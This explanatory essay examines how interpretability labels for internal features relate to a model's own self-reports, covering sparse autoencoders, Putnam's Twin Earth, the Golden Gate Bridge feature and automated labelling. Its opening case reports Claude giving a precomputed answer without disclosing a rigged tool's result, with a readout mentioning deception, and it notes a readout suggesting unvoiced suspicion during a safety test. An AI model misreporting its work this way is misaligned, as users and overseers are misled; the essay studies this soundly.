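# What a model's internal states mean: interpretability labels compared with the model's own reports

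## Two ways of saying what an internal state means

Before Anthropic released its language model Claude Opus 4.6, researchers at the company asked it to do arithmetic with a code tool they had secretly rigged to return 492. Claude answered 491 without mentioning the tool's result. The researchers had trained a second model to turn Claude's internal states into text, and its output included an explanation missing from Claude's reply, that Claude had worked out 491 beforehand and was relying on that number instead of the tool's.

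*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports this case. The disagreement is relatively mild, since Claude did not deny anything. But its instructions presented the tool's output as hidden from the user and told it to report results accurately, so a user would naturally take 491 for the tool's result. The description from outside and the model's own words are two sources of evidence about what was going on inside the model, and here they do not match.

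Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a system is doing in terms a person can understand. Many interpretability researchers look for patterns inside neural networks and describe what each one stands for, such as cats or uncertainty. These descriptions are called labels, and they may come from a person, a classifier or another model. People can also ask a language model what it is thinking about, how it reached an answer, or what its goals are. Both methods matter for safety because developers would like to know a model's goals before they let it act on its own, but either method can mislead them. When the two conflict, it is hard to say which to believe without some account of how a list of numbers comes to be about anything. Philosophers have worked on a closely related problem, how thoughts come to be about things, since at least the 1970s.

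### Activations, features and reports

A language model processes text entirely as numbers. It works in stages, called layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each position in the text. When Claude reads "the cat sat", it computes one list for "cat" at an early layer, a revised list for "cat" at the next, and so on. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, puts the length of each list at somewhere over 10,000 numbers in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

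A single number in the list seldom stands for one clear thing, so researchers look for directions, which are fixed proportions among many of the numbers. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) introduces the idea with a well-known example of word arithmetic from 2013. Subtracting a network's list for "man" from its list for "king" and adding its list for "woman" gives a result close to its list for "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" is a direction, and it seems to stand for gender. A feature is a direction or unit that researchers treat as standing for one thing.

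One way to look for a feature is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads one chosen property off the activations. In Chalmers's example, researchers show a network many pictures, some of cats and some not, record the activations, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. If it does this well, the activations carry information about cats, but activations also carry information about many things that the network may never use. Chalmers also describes a stronger case, in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and then successfully trained probes to tell from its activations whether, for example, a black tile was on square e4. When the researchers changed the activations from the pattern for a black tile to the pattern for a white one, the network's moves changed to suit a white tile.

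A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, the tool behind much recent work on features, starts without a list of things to find. It is a small network that takes in an activation and has to reproduce it, with one very wide layer in the middle, and its training penalises it for using many of the middle units at once. The result is an approximate recipe for each activation:

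x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the activation, each d is a direction, and each f is the current strength of that direction. Training minimises the squared error between x and its reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to |f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₙ|, which pushes most of the strengths to zero. Anthropic's largest version from 2024 had about 34 million units, with around 100 active at a time. For one word in a sentence about a ferry in fog, the tool might return a unit for boats, a unit for bad weather, a few dozen others, and millions of zeros. Chalmers reports that just under half of the units seemed to have an interpretation, though he adds that Claude itself did the interpreting.

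Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations, or strengthening an existing one, to see how the output changes. Ronge and colleagues describe an example from Anthropic in which Claude 3 Sonnet was asked for the best way to get to the grocery store down the street and answered "Walk." When the model's transit infrastructure feature was set to five times its normal maximum, the answer became "Walk across the bridge".

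A self-report is what a model says when asked about its own states, methods or goals. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, define self-reports as statements about the model's own nature, inner workings or behaviour. In an experiment from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude to think silently of a sport and then name it. Claude named soccer, which matched the label the researchers had already read off its internal state. When they repeated the experiment and replaced the soccer pattern with an equally strong rugby pattern, Claude said rugby, which is good evidence that its report depended on the internal state.

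### The state and what it is about

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. On a map, the vehicle is the lines on the paper, and the content is the country they depict. In a neural network, the vehicle is a direction or a pattern of activation, whose position and size a researcher can measure. The content is whatever that pattern is about, such as cats, a black tile on e4, or the number 491.

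Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" both for parts of a network and for things in the world. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's essay on interpretability, collects examples from two influential papers. In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that "Features are connected by weights". Here "features" must mean parts of the network, because weights are the strengths of connections inside it. Elsewhere in the same paper, they wrote of neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of dogs. Two years later, Elhage and colleagues mostly used the word for things in the world, such as a dog snout or the colour red, but occasionally slipped into calling neurons or directions features.

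The slip matters because finding the vehicle does not settle the content. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct a network's activations accurately from few parts. Its training uses no labels such as "cat" or "deceit", so the directions it produces have no names. "We found the cat feature" therefore makes two claims, that a certain direction plays some role in the network and that the direction is about cats. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates the two and lists what fixes the content of a model's representations among the field's open questions.

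Chalmers gives an example in which one of the two claims may be true and the other false. Researchers found a unit in Claude that is active when the model flatters its user, and gave it a label related to sycophancy. But a person can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, let alone thinking of it at the time. So the unit may reflect something the model is doing rather than something it is thinking about.

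Knowing what a model is representing is also not enough to identify its goals. Suppose a researcher correctly labels the concepts *kill* and *humans* as active in a model. Chalmers points out that the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if the researcher knows the whole proposition, the model might want it to be true, believe it, or only be supposing it for the sake of argument. Checking a model's stated goals requires identifying both the proposition and the model's attitude towards it, but most of the methods above identify only concepts.

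### Twin Earth

The directions come without names, and because there are millions of them, another language model usually names them. In the standard procedure, as Ronge and colleagues describe it, a language model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a description of what they have in common. A model then uses that description to predict how active the feature will be on new passages, and the description is scored by how well these predictions correlate with its actual activity. The label is therefore based only on the text that activates the feature, not on how the feature affects the model's behaviour.

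This practice fits content externalism, the philosophical view that what a state means depends partly on things outside the system that has it. The best-known argument for it is in *The meaning of 'meaning'* (Putnam, 1975). Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is like ours in nearly every respect. The liquid in its rivers and seas looks, tastes and behaves like water, and its people call it "water", but it has a different chemical formula from H₂O, which Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry, Oscar on Earth has a counterpart on Twin Earth with the same appearance, feelings, thoughts and inner monologue. When Oscar says "water" he is talking about H₂O, but his twin is talking about XYZ. They are in the same psychological state and mean different things, so the state alone does not determine what they mean.

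Putnam drew the conclusion for words, and other philosophers extended it to thoughts. On their view, Oscar believes that there is water in the ocean, and his twin believes something else. Putnam also said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two were exactly alike, yet his word "elm" still meant elms. This example points towards social externalism, the view that meaning depends partly on how other speakers use a word. Tyler Burge later developed this view using the example of a patient who misuses the word "arthritis".

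A network can stand in for Oscar. Take two exact copies of one language model and run one on Earth's writings from 1750 and the other on Twin Earth's, which match them letter for letter. Every activation in one copy has its double in the other. A labeller on Earth finds a direction that is active on passages about rivers and thirst, and writes "water", meaning H₂O. A labeller on Twin Earth finds the same direction, writes the same word, and means XYZ. No amount of staring at the numbers would show either of them which liquid was in question. They get that from where they and the texts are, and so labelling by triggering inputs is externalist in practice whether or not the labellers have heard of Putnam. (With a model that has only ever met text, there is the further puzzle of whether a label should name the liquid or the writing about it, which comes to a head with a famous feature for the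 Golden Gate Bridge.)

Chalmers considers externalism a manageable difficulty for interpretability. Researchers can allow an interpreter to know facts about the environment. Or they can settle for what he calls narrow content, which depends only on what is inside the system, and write "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". He thinks little is lost for most purposes. That seems right for water but is less clear for a goal, because the purpose of a safety check may be to distinguish a thing from something that merely looks like it.

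### A cow on a dark night

Even if a state's triggers can supply a label for it, they may not settle what it means. The simplest theory on which they do is that a state means *horse* if horses cause it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the standard objection famous. Suppose someone sees a cow across a field on a dark night and thinks "horse". We would call this a mistake, but the cow caused the thought, and other cows on dark nights would cause it again. Under this theory, the thought therefore means something more like *horse or cow on a dark night*, which makes it true. Every mistake becomes a correct use of a wider concept, so the theory fails, because thoughts can be false. The disjunction problem is to explain why a state that both A and B cause means A rather than "A or B".

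*Causal Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the problem in this form to a 1984 paper by Fodor and adds more unwanted triggers. A fox at an odd angle can make a person think "dog", and so could LSD or the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" Even when a person sees a dog in broad daylight, the dog causes the thought through a pattern of light on the retina. That pattern causes the thought just as reliably, so the theory has to explain why the thought is about the dog and not the pattern. Philosophers have tried to pick out the right causes by appealing to normal conditions, to the function a state has acquired, or to the way some causal links depend on others. None of these proposals has won general agreement.

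Features in language models raise this problem. Ronge and colleagues took their title from a feature for coffee, found in the open model Llama 3.1, that also activates on coffins. The feature might mean "coffee" and activate by mistake on a word that begins with the same letters, it might mean "coffee or coffins", or it might only be about the letters. A longer list of triggers could help test the last interpretation, since a feature that activates on "espresso" is not only about spelling. But no list, however long, can separate "means coffee, with errors" from "means coffee or coffins, without errors", because both predict the same list.

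Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that no amount of correlation closes this gap, and that researchers also need an account of what the state is for. They cite a recent proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible accidental correlations between a model's activations and any property of interest grows with the size of the model. The proof comes from a debate about whether large models come to resemble one another, but it is a problem for labels generally, because a bigger network has more directions that happen to fit a given description.

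### What fixes content, and what is evidence of it

The content of a word can be fixed before anyone has evidence of what it is. In 1750, the stuff in the rivers around Oscar already settled what his word "water" stood for, but nobody on either planet had any evidence of it. Putnam supposes that their scientists would have needed about fifty years to find out. Something can also be excellent evidence of content without fixing it. If a friend says that she was just thinking of her brother, her saying so is a very good reason to believe it, but she was already thinking of him before she spoke.

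Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, illustrate the first half of the distinction with an invented bank customer, Lucie. An AI system called SmartCredit gives her a score of 550, and the bank turns down her mortgage. When she asks what "550" means, the bank tells her it is a poor creditworthiness rating. She then asks what makes it mean that. The bank shows her the network, with its many thousands of weighted connections, but this doesn't answer her question, because with different training data the same program could have learned to predict her politics or her favourite films. Cappelen and Dever look for the answer outside the machine, in the history that connects its outputs to people who are credit risks. They add that existing externalist theories rely too heavily on how humans work and need changing to fit AI systems.

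In interpretability, it is easy to confuse how we find out what a state means with what makes it mean that, because the methods for the first resemble theories of the second. Chalmers sorts these theories into two broad families. In one, a state represents whatever it carries information about, and in the other, it represents whatever it leads the system to deal with or act on. Researchers who label a feature by its triggers use the first idea, and researchers who steer a model with a feature use the second. Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither idea gives a complete theory, because the first works well for perception but badly for things like addition or democracy, and the second often can't settle which of several contents a state has. But a researcher can treat triggers as evidence of what a feature means without believing that they give it that meaning.

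Reports need the same care, because a true report can be poor evidence. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example. A model may say, correctly, that it is a transformer-based language model only because its training included that sentence, without inspecting anything. Its statement would be good evidence about its training but almost none about its present state.

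The readout in the 491 case has the same difficulty, even though it came from looking inside, because it is text that a language model wrote about an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a critique of the method, borrows an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who treated people's reports about their own minds as texts that express what they believe about themselves, true or not. By that standard, we can learn from the readout alone how the second model describes Claude's state, but not whether the description is correct. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede much of this. In one safety test their tool produced the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", though Claude had voiced no suspicion, and they write that the model's true belief is unobservable. They then changed the situation in ways that should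 raise or lower suspicion, and the readouts changed accordingly. This is reasonable evidence about the state's content, but it leaves open what that content consists in.

The state behind Claude's answer is a fair test of what gives an internal state its meaning, because the readout was ambiguous. The readout mentioned deception and an awareness that something was incorrect only at the point where Claude wrote 491. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered a mismatch between two numbers, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. If someone had asked Claude and it had sincerely denied any thought of deceiving, there would still be the question of whether the state was about deception.

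The correlations behind a label may fix the state's content. In that case, we can find the content by checking what activates the pattern across a large amount of text. If deceit activates it, the state was about deceit and Claude's denial was false, even if sincere, just as Oscar could have been sincerely wrong about what water is made of. Anyone who holds this view needs to solve the disjunction problem, because deceit and mismatched numbers will often appear in the same passages.

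The model's own report might instead determine what the state means. People already grant one another something like this, called first-person authority, which is the presumption that a speaker's sincere statements about their own mind are true. A strong version would say that a state's being about rugby consists entirely in the speaker's readiness to say "rugby" when asked, so a labeller who disagrees is wrong. The soccer experiment seems to count against this view, because the researchers changed the state and the report changed with it, as if the report described something already there. A defender could answer that the readiness to say "rugby" was part of what the researchers put in.

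The label and the report may also both track something else that determines what the state means, perhaps the job that training gave the state within the network. They are then like two instruments measuring the same quantity. If they conflict, at least one is wrong, but the conflict does not show which, so it makes sense to look for a third. In the 491 case, a separate method that traces how features influence an answer found a feature for "ends in 91" outcompeting a feature for "ends in 92" that came from the tool's result. This supports the explanation that the answer was worked out in advance, but it is not evidence for or against the mention of deception.

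Perhaps nothing determines exactly what the state means. English may have no word for the pattern, with "deception" and "mismatch" both passable translations, in which case part of the dispute is about vocabulary. Many labels would still be clearly wrong, such as "horses", which no reading of the evidence supports. If the state represents a goal, the remaining vagueness could matter a good deal, because two descriptions that fit every situation a model has encountered so far may call for different actions in the next one.

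## The Golden Gate Bridge feature: a bridge, or text about a bridge?

The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is probably the most famous feature in interpretability. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from the model's middle layer. In the largest, they found a feature whose strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge. They then gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. This feature had the highest average activity of any feature in all six languages. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text.

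The label fits less well when the feature is weakly active. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score how well the label fitted the text in about a thousand examples of the feature's activity. The label fitted well when activity was strong, but weak activity also appeared on text about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, critical notes posted online, objects that the bridge is irrelevant most of the time the feature is active, and that naming features after their strongest triggers gives a false sense of security. The researchers expect very weak activity to mean little, and point out that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. That is a fair defence, but it means "Golden Gate Bridge" describes only the feature's strongest activity.

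The feature became famous after researchers held it at ten times its usual maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally answered that it was an AI model and had none. With the feature turned up, Anthropic quotes it as replying, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge… my physical form is the iconic bridge itself…", and it mentioned the bridge in answer to almost any question.

The researchers' descriptions leave some doubt about what the feature represents. Templeton and colleagues say it responds to descriptions of the bridge or references to it, which are pieces of language, while Anthropic, in a post published the same week, calls it the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature's responses to translations and pictures show that it doesn't simply stand for three English words. They are much weaker evidence on whether it represents the bridge itself or what people write, say and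 photograph about it, because the inputs that activate it most strongly are both references to the bridge and pieces of human communication.

### What the feature carries information about

On the simplest theories, a state represents whatever it carries information about. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the standard measure, called mutual information:

I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z)

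Here R is the feature's activity and z is some fact. H(R) measures how unpredictable the activity is, and H(R | z) measures how unpredictable it remains once you know z. Suppose half the passages in a collection are about the bridge, and the feature is active on exactly those. If you don't know a passage's topic, the activity is as unpredictable as a coin toss, so H(R) is one bit. If you do know the topic, you can predict the activity with certainty, so H(R | z) is zero. The feature therefore carries one bit of information about the topic. Now let z be whether the bridge was open to traffic on the day the passage was written. Knowing that would barely help you predict the activity, so the feature carries almost no information about the state of the bridge.

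That seems to count against the usual label, but one feature is only part of a network. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that language models represent the world by the standards of informational theories. They rely on probes that recover facts about the world from activations. Gurnee and Tegmark, for example, recovered the locations of landmarks and the dates of events this way.

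But this information reaches a model through text, and people often write about things that are absent, past or invented. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) replies that our own connections to the things we talk about are often no more direct. Nobody alive has met Napoleon, yet we can think about him. However, information passes from the bridge to a writer's thought to a sentence, and the formula for mutual information doesn't determine which of these the feature represents. If anything, it favours the sentence, which is closest to the feature and predicts it best, so "text about the Golden Gate Bridge" is the safer label on information alone.

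### What the model does with it

Yetman thinks information is too cheap to be enough. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. It doesn't represent the ink, because nobody uses the map to do anything about ink. Yetman therefore gives four conditions that are together sufficient for a state of a system to represent something:

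- the state carries information about that thing
- the system can exploit the information
- exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the thing, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances
- the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour

Turning up the Golden Gate feature makes Claude talk about the bridge, which is evidence that Claude can use the feature and that the feature affects what Claude writes. This is weaker evidence that the feature enables robust behaviour, meaning that it helps Claude with the bridge in ordinary use. A more direct test would be to set the feature to zero and see whether Claude's answers about the bridge get worse. Templeton and colleagues ran similar tests on other features. In one, the prompt had John say that he wanted to be alone, and they measured which features made Claude continue with "sad" instead of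 "happy". A feature for sadness and a feature for wanting to be alone mattered most.

Suppose the Golden Gate feature also meets the four conditions. Writing a paragraph about the bridge is behaviour related both to the bridge and to text about the bridge, so the conditions make two rival labels true: "Golden Gate Bridge" and "text about the Golden Gate Bridge". Yetman is explicitly neutral on whether language models represent the wider world or only features of text.

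### Neighbours of the bridge

A well-known thought experiment supports the "only text" view. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands and talking by undersea telegraph. A clever octopus listens in, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and starts answering one of them. It can reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never seen a coconut and has no way to connect the signal with one. Bender and Koller concluded that a model trained only on text is in the same position.

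One reply is that the octopus's internal states could have the same structure as life on the islands. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) examines this idea. A structural correspondence matches internal states to outside things so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. In a rat's brain, for instance, cells that respond to adjacent places tend to be active together, and the rat may use this arrangement to plan routes.

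Templeton and colleagues measured how close the Golden Gate feature's direction was to those of other features. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio were nearby, followed by Lake Tahoe, Yosemite and Solano County, then more distant features for attractions such as the Isle of Skye. That order could reflect geography, but Anthropic also lists the Golden State Warriors, Governor Gavin Newsom, Hitchcock's *Vertigo* and the 1906 earthquake, which happened three decades before the bridge opened, among the neighbours. Writing about San Francisco connects these to the bridge more closely than a map would. They also have a real connection to the same city, which makes it harder to tell whether the arrangement reflects the world or writing about it.

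Williams adds that such correspondences are easy to find, but they count only if the system exploits them, meaning that its processing is sensitive to the internal relations and its success depends on how well they match the outside ones. Merullo and colleagues provide some evidence of this sensitivity in language models. They extracted the vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" inside a model and added it elsewhere, where it could turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". It had no effect in 37% of cases.

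There is less evidence about success. Chen and colleagues pushed the activations of two models away from the patterns that a probe associated with a city's true coordinates, and the models became worse at naming the city's country. Williams argues that because both models had only learned to predict text, they should have been scored on how probable their answers were rather than how true. Williams also points out that the experiment did not test the competing structure, the pattern of which words occur together. Williams proposes changing a model's internal geometry to match the real world more closely in one run and word statistics more closely in another, using cases where the two differ. For example, people probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. If the model relies on the real-world structure, the first change should help it more. Without a similar test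 on the features around the bridge feature, a structural theory can't settle whether the label should be "the bridge" or "text about the bridge".

### What training rewarded

Teleosemantics is a family of theories that try to break such ties by looking at history. On these theories, a state represents whatever past selection gave it the function of tracking. The standard example is a frog that flicks its tongue at small dark flying things. The habit persisted among the frog's ancestors because those things were usually food. So the state behind the flick represents food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, describes correct use on this view as following the precedent of the state's evolutionary ancestors.

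Language models have training instead of ancestors in that sense. In pretraining, the long first stage, a model predicts the next word or part of a word in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's connections according to how wrong it was. Williams argues that this rewards only probable text. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone has heard. A model that answers "Warsaw" is wrong if its task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people write. Williams takes the task of a model with only pretraining to be prediction, although the model might represent the real world as a step towards predicting text.

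Many models then go through fine-tuning with human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training. Raters often mark answers down for being false. Williams therefore thinks this stage can give a model the task of telling the truth, and thereby favor the development of states that track the world. Templeton and colleagues studied Claude 3 Sonnet, a fine-tuned model, so by this reasoning the label "Golden Gate Bridge" could well be true of its feature.

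*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) starts from the same theory but reaches a less generous conclusion. It argues that the features of pretrained models represent statistics about which words appear together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in training texts and ratings. On this view, the feature would be about patterns in writing on the bridge before fine-tuning and about people's beliefs about the bridge afterwards, so the usual label would, strictly speaking, be false at both stages. The paper adds that a model can be competent about the world without representing it, at least where understanding is concerned.

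The disagreement with Williams is about what raters reward. Suppose they all believe that the Golden Gate Bridge is named for its colour, when the name comes from the strait it crosses. They will prefer the false answer, and training will reinforce it, which suggests that the model was learning to match their beliefs. But raters are mostly right about such things, and sometimes right because they have checked. The facts then help explain why training favoured some answers over others, much as the food value of flies helps explain the frog's habit. Examining the training history won't settle whether raters rewarded agreement with their beliefs or with the facts, because the history contains both.

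In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) argues for the sceptical view that a language model only borrows its connection to the world from the human raters. Teleosemantics gained its credibility from animals without language, which evolution selected for feeding and fleeing; a frog that misses the fly goes hungry. A language model's training instead selects for adequate language.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that at least some language models meet the conditions for referring to the world. In a blog post on the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to models trained on board games, whose internal board positions affect their moves, as a sign that prediction alone can select for states that track whatever produced the data. They also say that a model that takes in images still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns of pixels, so the feature's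 response to pictures doesn't decide the question. The board-game evidence is good, but a game transcript depends on very little besides the board, while what people write about a bridge also depends on films, fashions and other people's mistakes.

Both sides' accounts must also be true of this particular feature. It probably formed in pretraining, since the internet has far more text about the bridge than any set of ratings does, and fine-tuning may have left it mostly unchanged. If so, the 2026 argument implies that the feature's content changed even though its triggers and effects did not. An externalist can accept this, since on that view Oscar and his twin can mean different things despite being internally identical. But then no examination of the feature alone would reveal the change.

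### Meaning borrowed from people

A borrowed connection to the world may be enough for a model's internal states to be about things in it. Cappelen and Dever adapt an idea from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who argued that people attach a name to a thing once and then pass the name from speaker to speaker. Later speakers can use the name to refer to that thing even if most of what they believe about it is wrong. On Cappelen and Dever's account, training attaches an AI system's states to things. The states of a network trained to detect stop signs could then be about stop signs even if its internal computation dealt only with red shapes.

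Applied to Claude, this makes the label true and turns the sceptics' main point into support for it. The people who wrote the training text were referring to the bridge, and the reference reached the model through that text. But Kripke's chain passes on words, and nobody ever used this direction in Claude's activations as a name. Kripke's speakers also intend to use a name as others do, and it is hard to attribute that intention to a direction. Cappelen and Dever can reply that a theory for AI should drop requirements that only suit human speakers, but the theory then has to explain what makes a state refer to one thing and not another.

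The purposes of designers and users could help determine what a feature represents. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes that an AI system's function is to do what people design, deploy or use it to do, regardless of what its training rewarded. The function of each part is what it contributes to that purpose. The paper's analogy is Roman concrete, which lasts in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but forming those plates was still the minerals' function, because it served the Romans' purpose for the concrete. On this view, if people use Claude to answer factual questions, and the feature helps by carrying information about the bridge, then it represents the bridge.

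This fits how interpretability researchers work, since they usually want to know whether a model does what we use it for now. But makers' intentions can also support the view that the feature represents text. Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that language models directly represent a class of appropriate writing that their makers have constructed. A theory based on our purposes is also hard to apply to safety. If a model had a hidden goal that nobody designed or wanted, the states serving that goal would contribute to none of our purposes, and it's unclear how those purposes could give the states any content.

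Bergman suggests that we can accept some of this disagreement, because a theory can assign a state several contents at once and still rule others out. The Golden Gate feature might then be about both the bridge and what people say about it, but definitely not about grapefruit. "Golden Gate Bridge" would be a correct label, though not the only one. That seems about right for a feature whose two candidate contents so rarely occur separately.

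### "I am the Golden Gate Bridge"

What the steered model said about itself is decent evidence for the label in one respect. The researchers had named the feature from its triggers alone. When they turned it up in conversations where it would normally have been inactive, the output was about the bridge. If the label had fit the triggers only by coincidence, this probably would not have happened.

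Claude's answer is much less useful as a self-report. The researchers asked about its physical form, and it falsely claimed to be the bridge. A model reporting on its own state might have said that it couldn't stop thinking about the bridge. In the soccer experiment, by contrast, Claude's task was to name what it had in mind, and its answer changed with its internal state.

Some philosophers would take the steered model's claim to be the bridge more seriously. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) discusses a later book in which Cappelen and Dever treat ChatGPT as a full cognitive agent that means what it says. If that holds for Claude too, the steered model may have believed that it was the bridge. That belief would be false, but it would still be about the bridge. This argument assumes that the model's words refer to the bridge, which the sceptics deny.

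The episode also does little to settle whether the feature represents the bridge or text about it. It provides little evidence for a teleosemantic account, because the feature was set to ten times its normal maximum, far outside the conditions in which training shaped it. On Yetman's account, the steered answers could count as evidence even though they were wrong, since a person who reads a map upside down and reliably gets lost is still using the map. But at that strength, we would expect Claude's answers to be full of fog, towers and orange paint whether the feature represented the bridge or everything people say about it.

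## One feature, two labels: what triggers it and what it does

The text that most strongly activates the Golden Gate feature is about the bridge, and so is the text Claude writes when researchers turn the feature up. A labeller could use either kind of text and write much the same label. For many other features, the two kinds of text suggest different labels, and the usual labelling method uses only one kind.

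### How a feature gets its label

Automatic labelling became popular in 2023 with OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 wrote a description for each of the 307,200 neurons (single units) in GPT-2, a much smaller model. Most descriptions scored poorly, but over 1,000 scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

Researchers soon applied the method to features from sparse autoencoders. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open version with three steps:

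1. They run 10 million tokens of text through the model (a token is a word or part of a word) and record where each feature is active, and how strongly.
2. For each feature they pick 40 short excerpts that activate it, highlight the tokens responsible, and ask another model, Llama 3.1 70B, to describe what the excerpts have in common. This costs about $200 per million features.
3. They give the description to a scoring model and measure how well it predicts the feature's activity on other excerpts.

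Labels can be scored in several ways. OpenAI's original method, called simulation, correlates predicted with actual activity token by token. Paulo and colleagues added tests that need less compute. In detection, the scoring model might get the label "American football positions, specifically the tight end" and a handful of sentences. It should pick the one about the Patriots' tight end and reject the one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. In fuzzing, some sentences have the wrong words highlighted, and the scoring model has to find the ones with the right words highlighted.

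A label can score perfectly on all these tests and still leave out what the feature does. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which could be making the next word start with a capital letter or counting sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, a follow-up from the same year, tested GPT-4's labels by intervening on the neurons and found that even the most confident labels had high error rates and little or no causal force.

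Some features are easier to describe by what they do than by what triggers them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes a model write words related to reputation, although no simple description fits the text that activates it. They also scored how well labels described features' effects. These scores had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing scores, so features with poor trigger labels were, on average, a little easier to describe by their effects.

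### Trade war, bidding war

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on text about competition in business and finance. A labeller who saw only its triggers would write something like "competitive business". But when the researchers amplify the feature, the model's output moves towards war. The two labels together suggest something neither would show alone, which is that the feature promotes "war" in social and commercial settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" or "culture war".

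To see how common such gaps are, they compared labels made from triggers with labels made from effects. One way to estimate a feature's effects is vocabulary projection:

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v_f)

Here v_f is the feature's direction, and LayerNorm rescales it as it does the model's final activation. W_U is the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token and normally turns the final activation into a score for each next token. Applied to the rescaled direction instead, W_U gives w, a list of how strongly the direction promotes each token. For the feature above, "war" should be near the top. Another model then writes a label from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens.

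This needs only one matrix multiplication, but it skips every layer between the feature and the output, and it works worse for features in early layers. The researchers therefore also used a direct method, TokenChange. They amplified each feature while the model processed 32 random passages, and recorded which tokens' scores changed most.

The researchers put each label through two tests. For the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the feature's average activity was higher on the first five. If the feature stayed at zero on all ten, the label failed, so pass rates can be far below half. For the output test, the model being studied continued openings such as "I think" while the researchers amplified either the labelled feature or one of two random ones. A judge model then chose which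 of the three sets of text matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

The study covered about 12,000 features and neurons from four models: Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B, Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, and GPT-2 small. Labels based on triggers usually did better on the input test, and labels based on effects usually did better on the output test, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 percentage points in the main results. The table gives some of the additional results, as percentages of labels that passed, for features from MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately.

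| Source of label | Llama-3.1 8B, input test | Llama-3.1 8B, output test | GPT-2 small, input test | GPT-2 small, output test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triggers | 56.4 | 49.6 | 39.7 | 34.0 |
| Vocabulary projection | 20.2 | 48.2 | 6.3 | 38.3 |
| TokenChange | 25.4 | 53.1 | 6.1 | 36.5 |

The large gaps are all on the input test. On the output test, the best effect label beats the trigger label by only about four points, with margins of error close to three, and GPT-2's results are barely better than guessing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that their output test is noisy. These results are therefore strong evidence that effects are a poor guide to triggers, but much weaker evidence that triggers are a poor guide to effects.

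On Gemma-2, combining the sources raised pass rates by 6 to 10 points over the best single method on both tests. Giving all the raw evidence to one labelling model generally worked best on the input test, while listing the separate labels worked best on the output test. Asking a model to merge the labels into one summary worked worse than either, so at least some of the gain seems to come from keeping more than one label.

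The researchers also compared the trigger and effect labels by hand for 100 Gemma-2 features whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar in 41% of cases. In 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, in another 23% the effect label was a more general version of the trigger label, and in 13% they had no clear relation.

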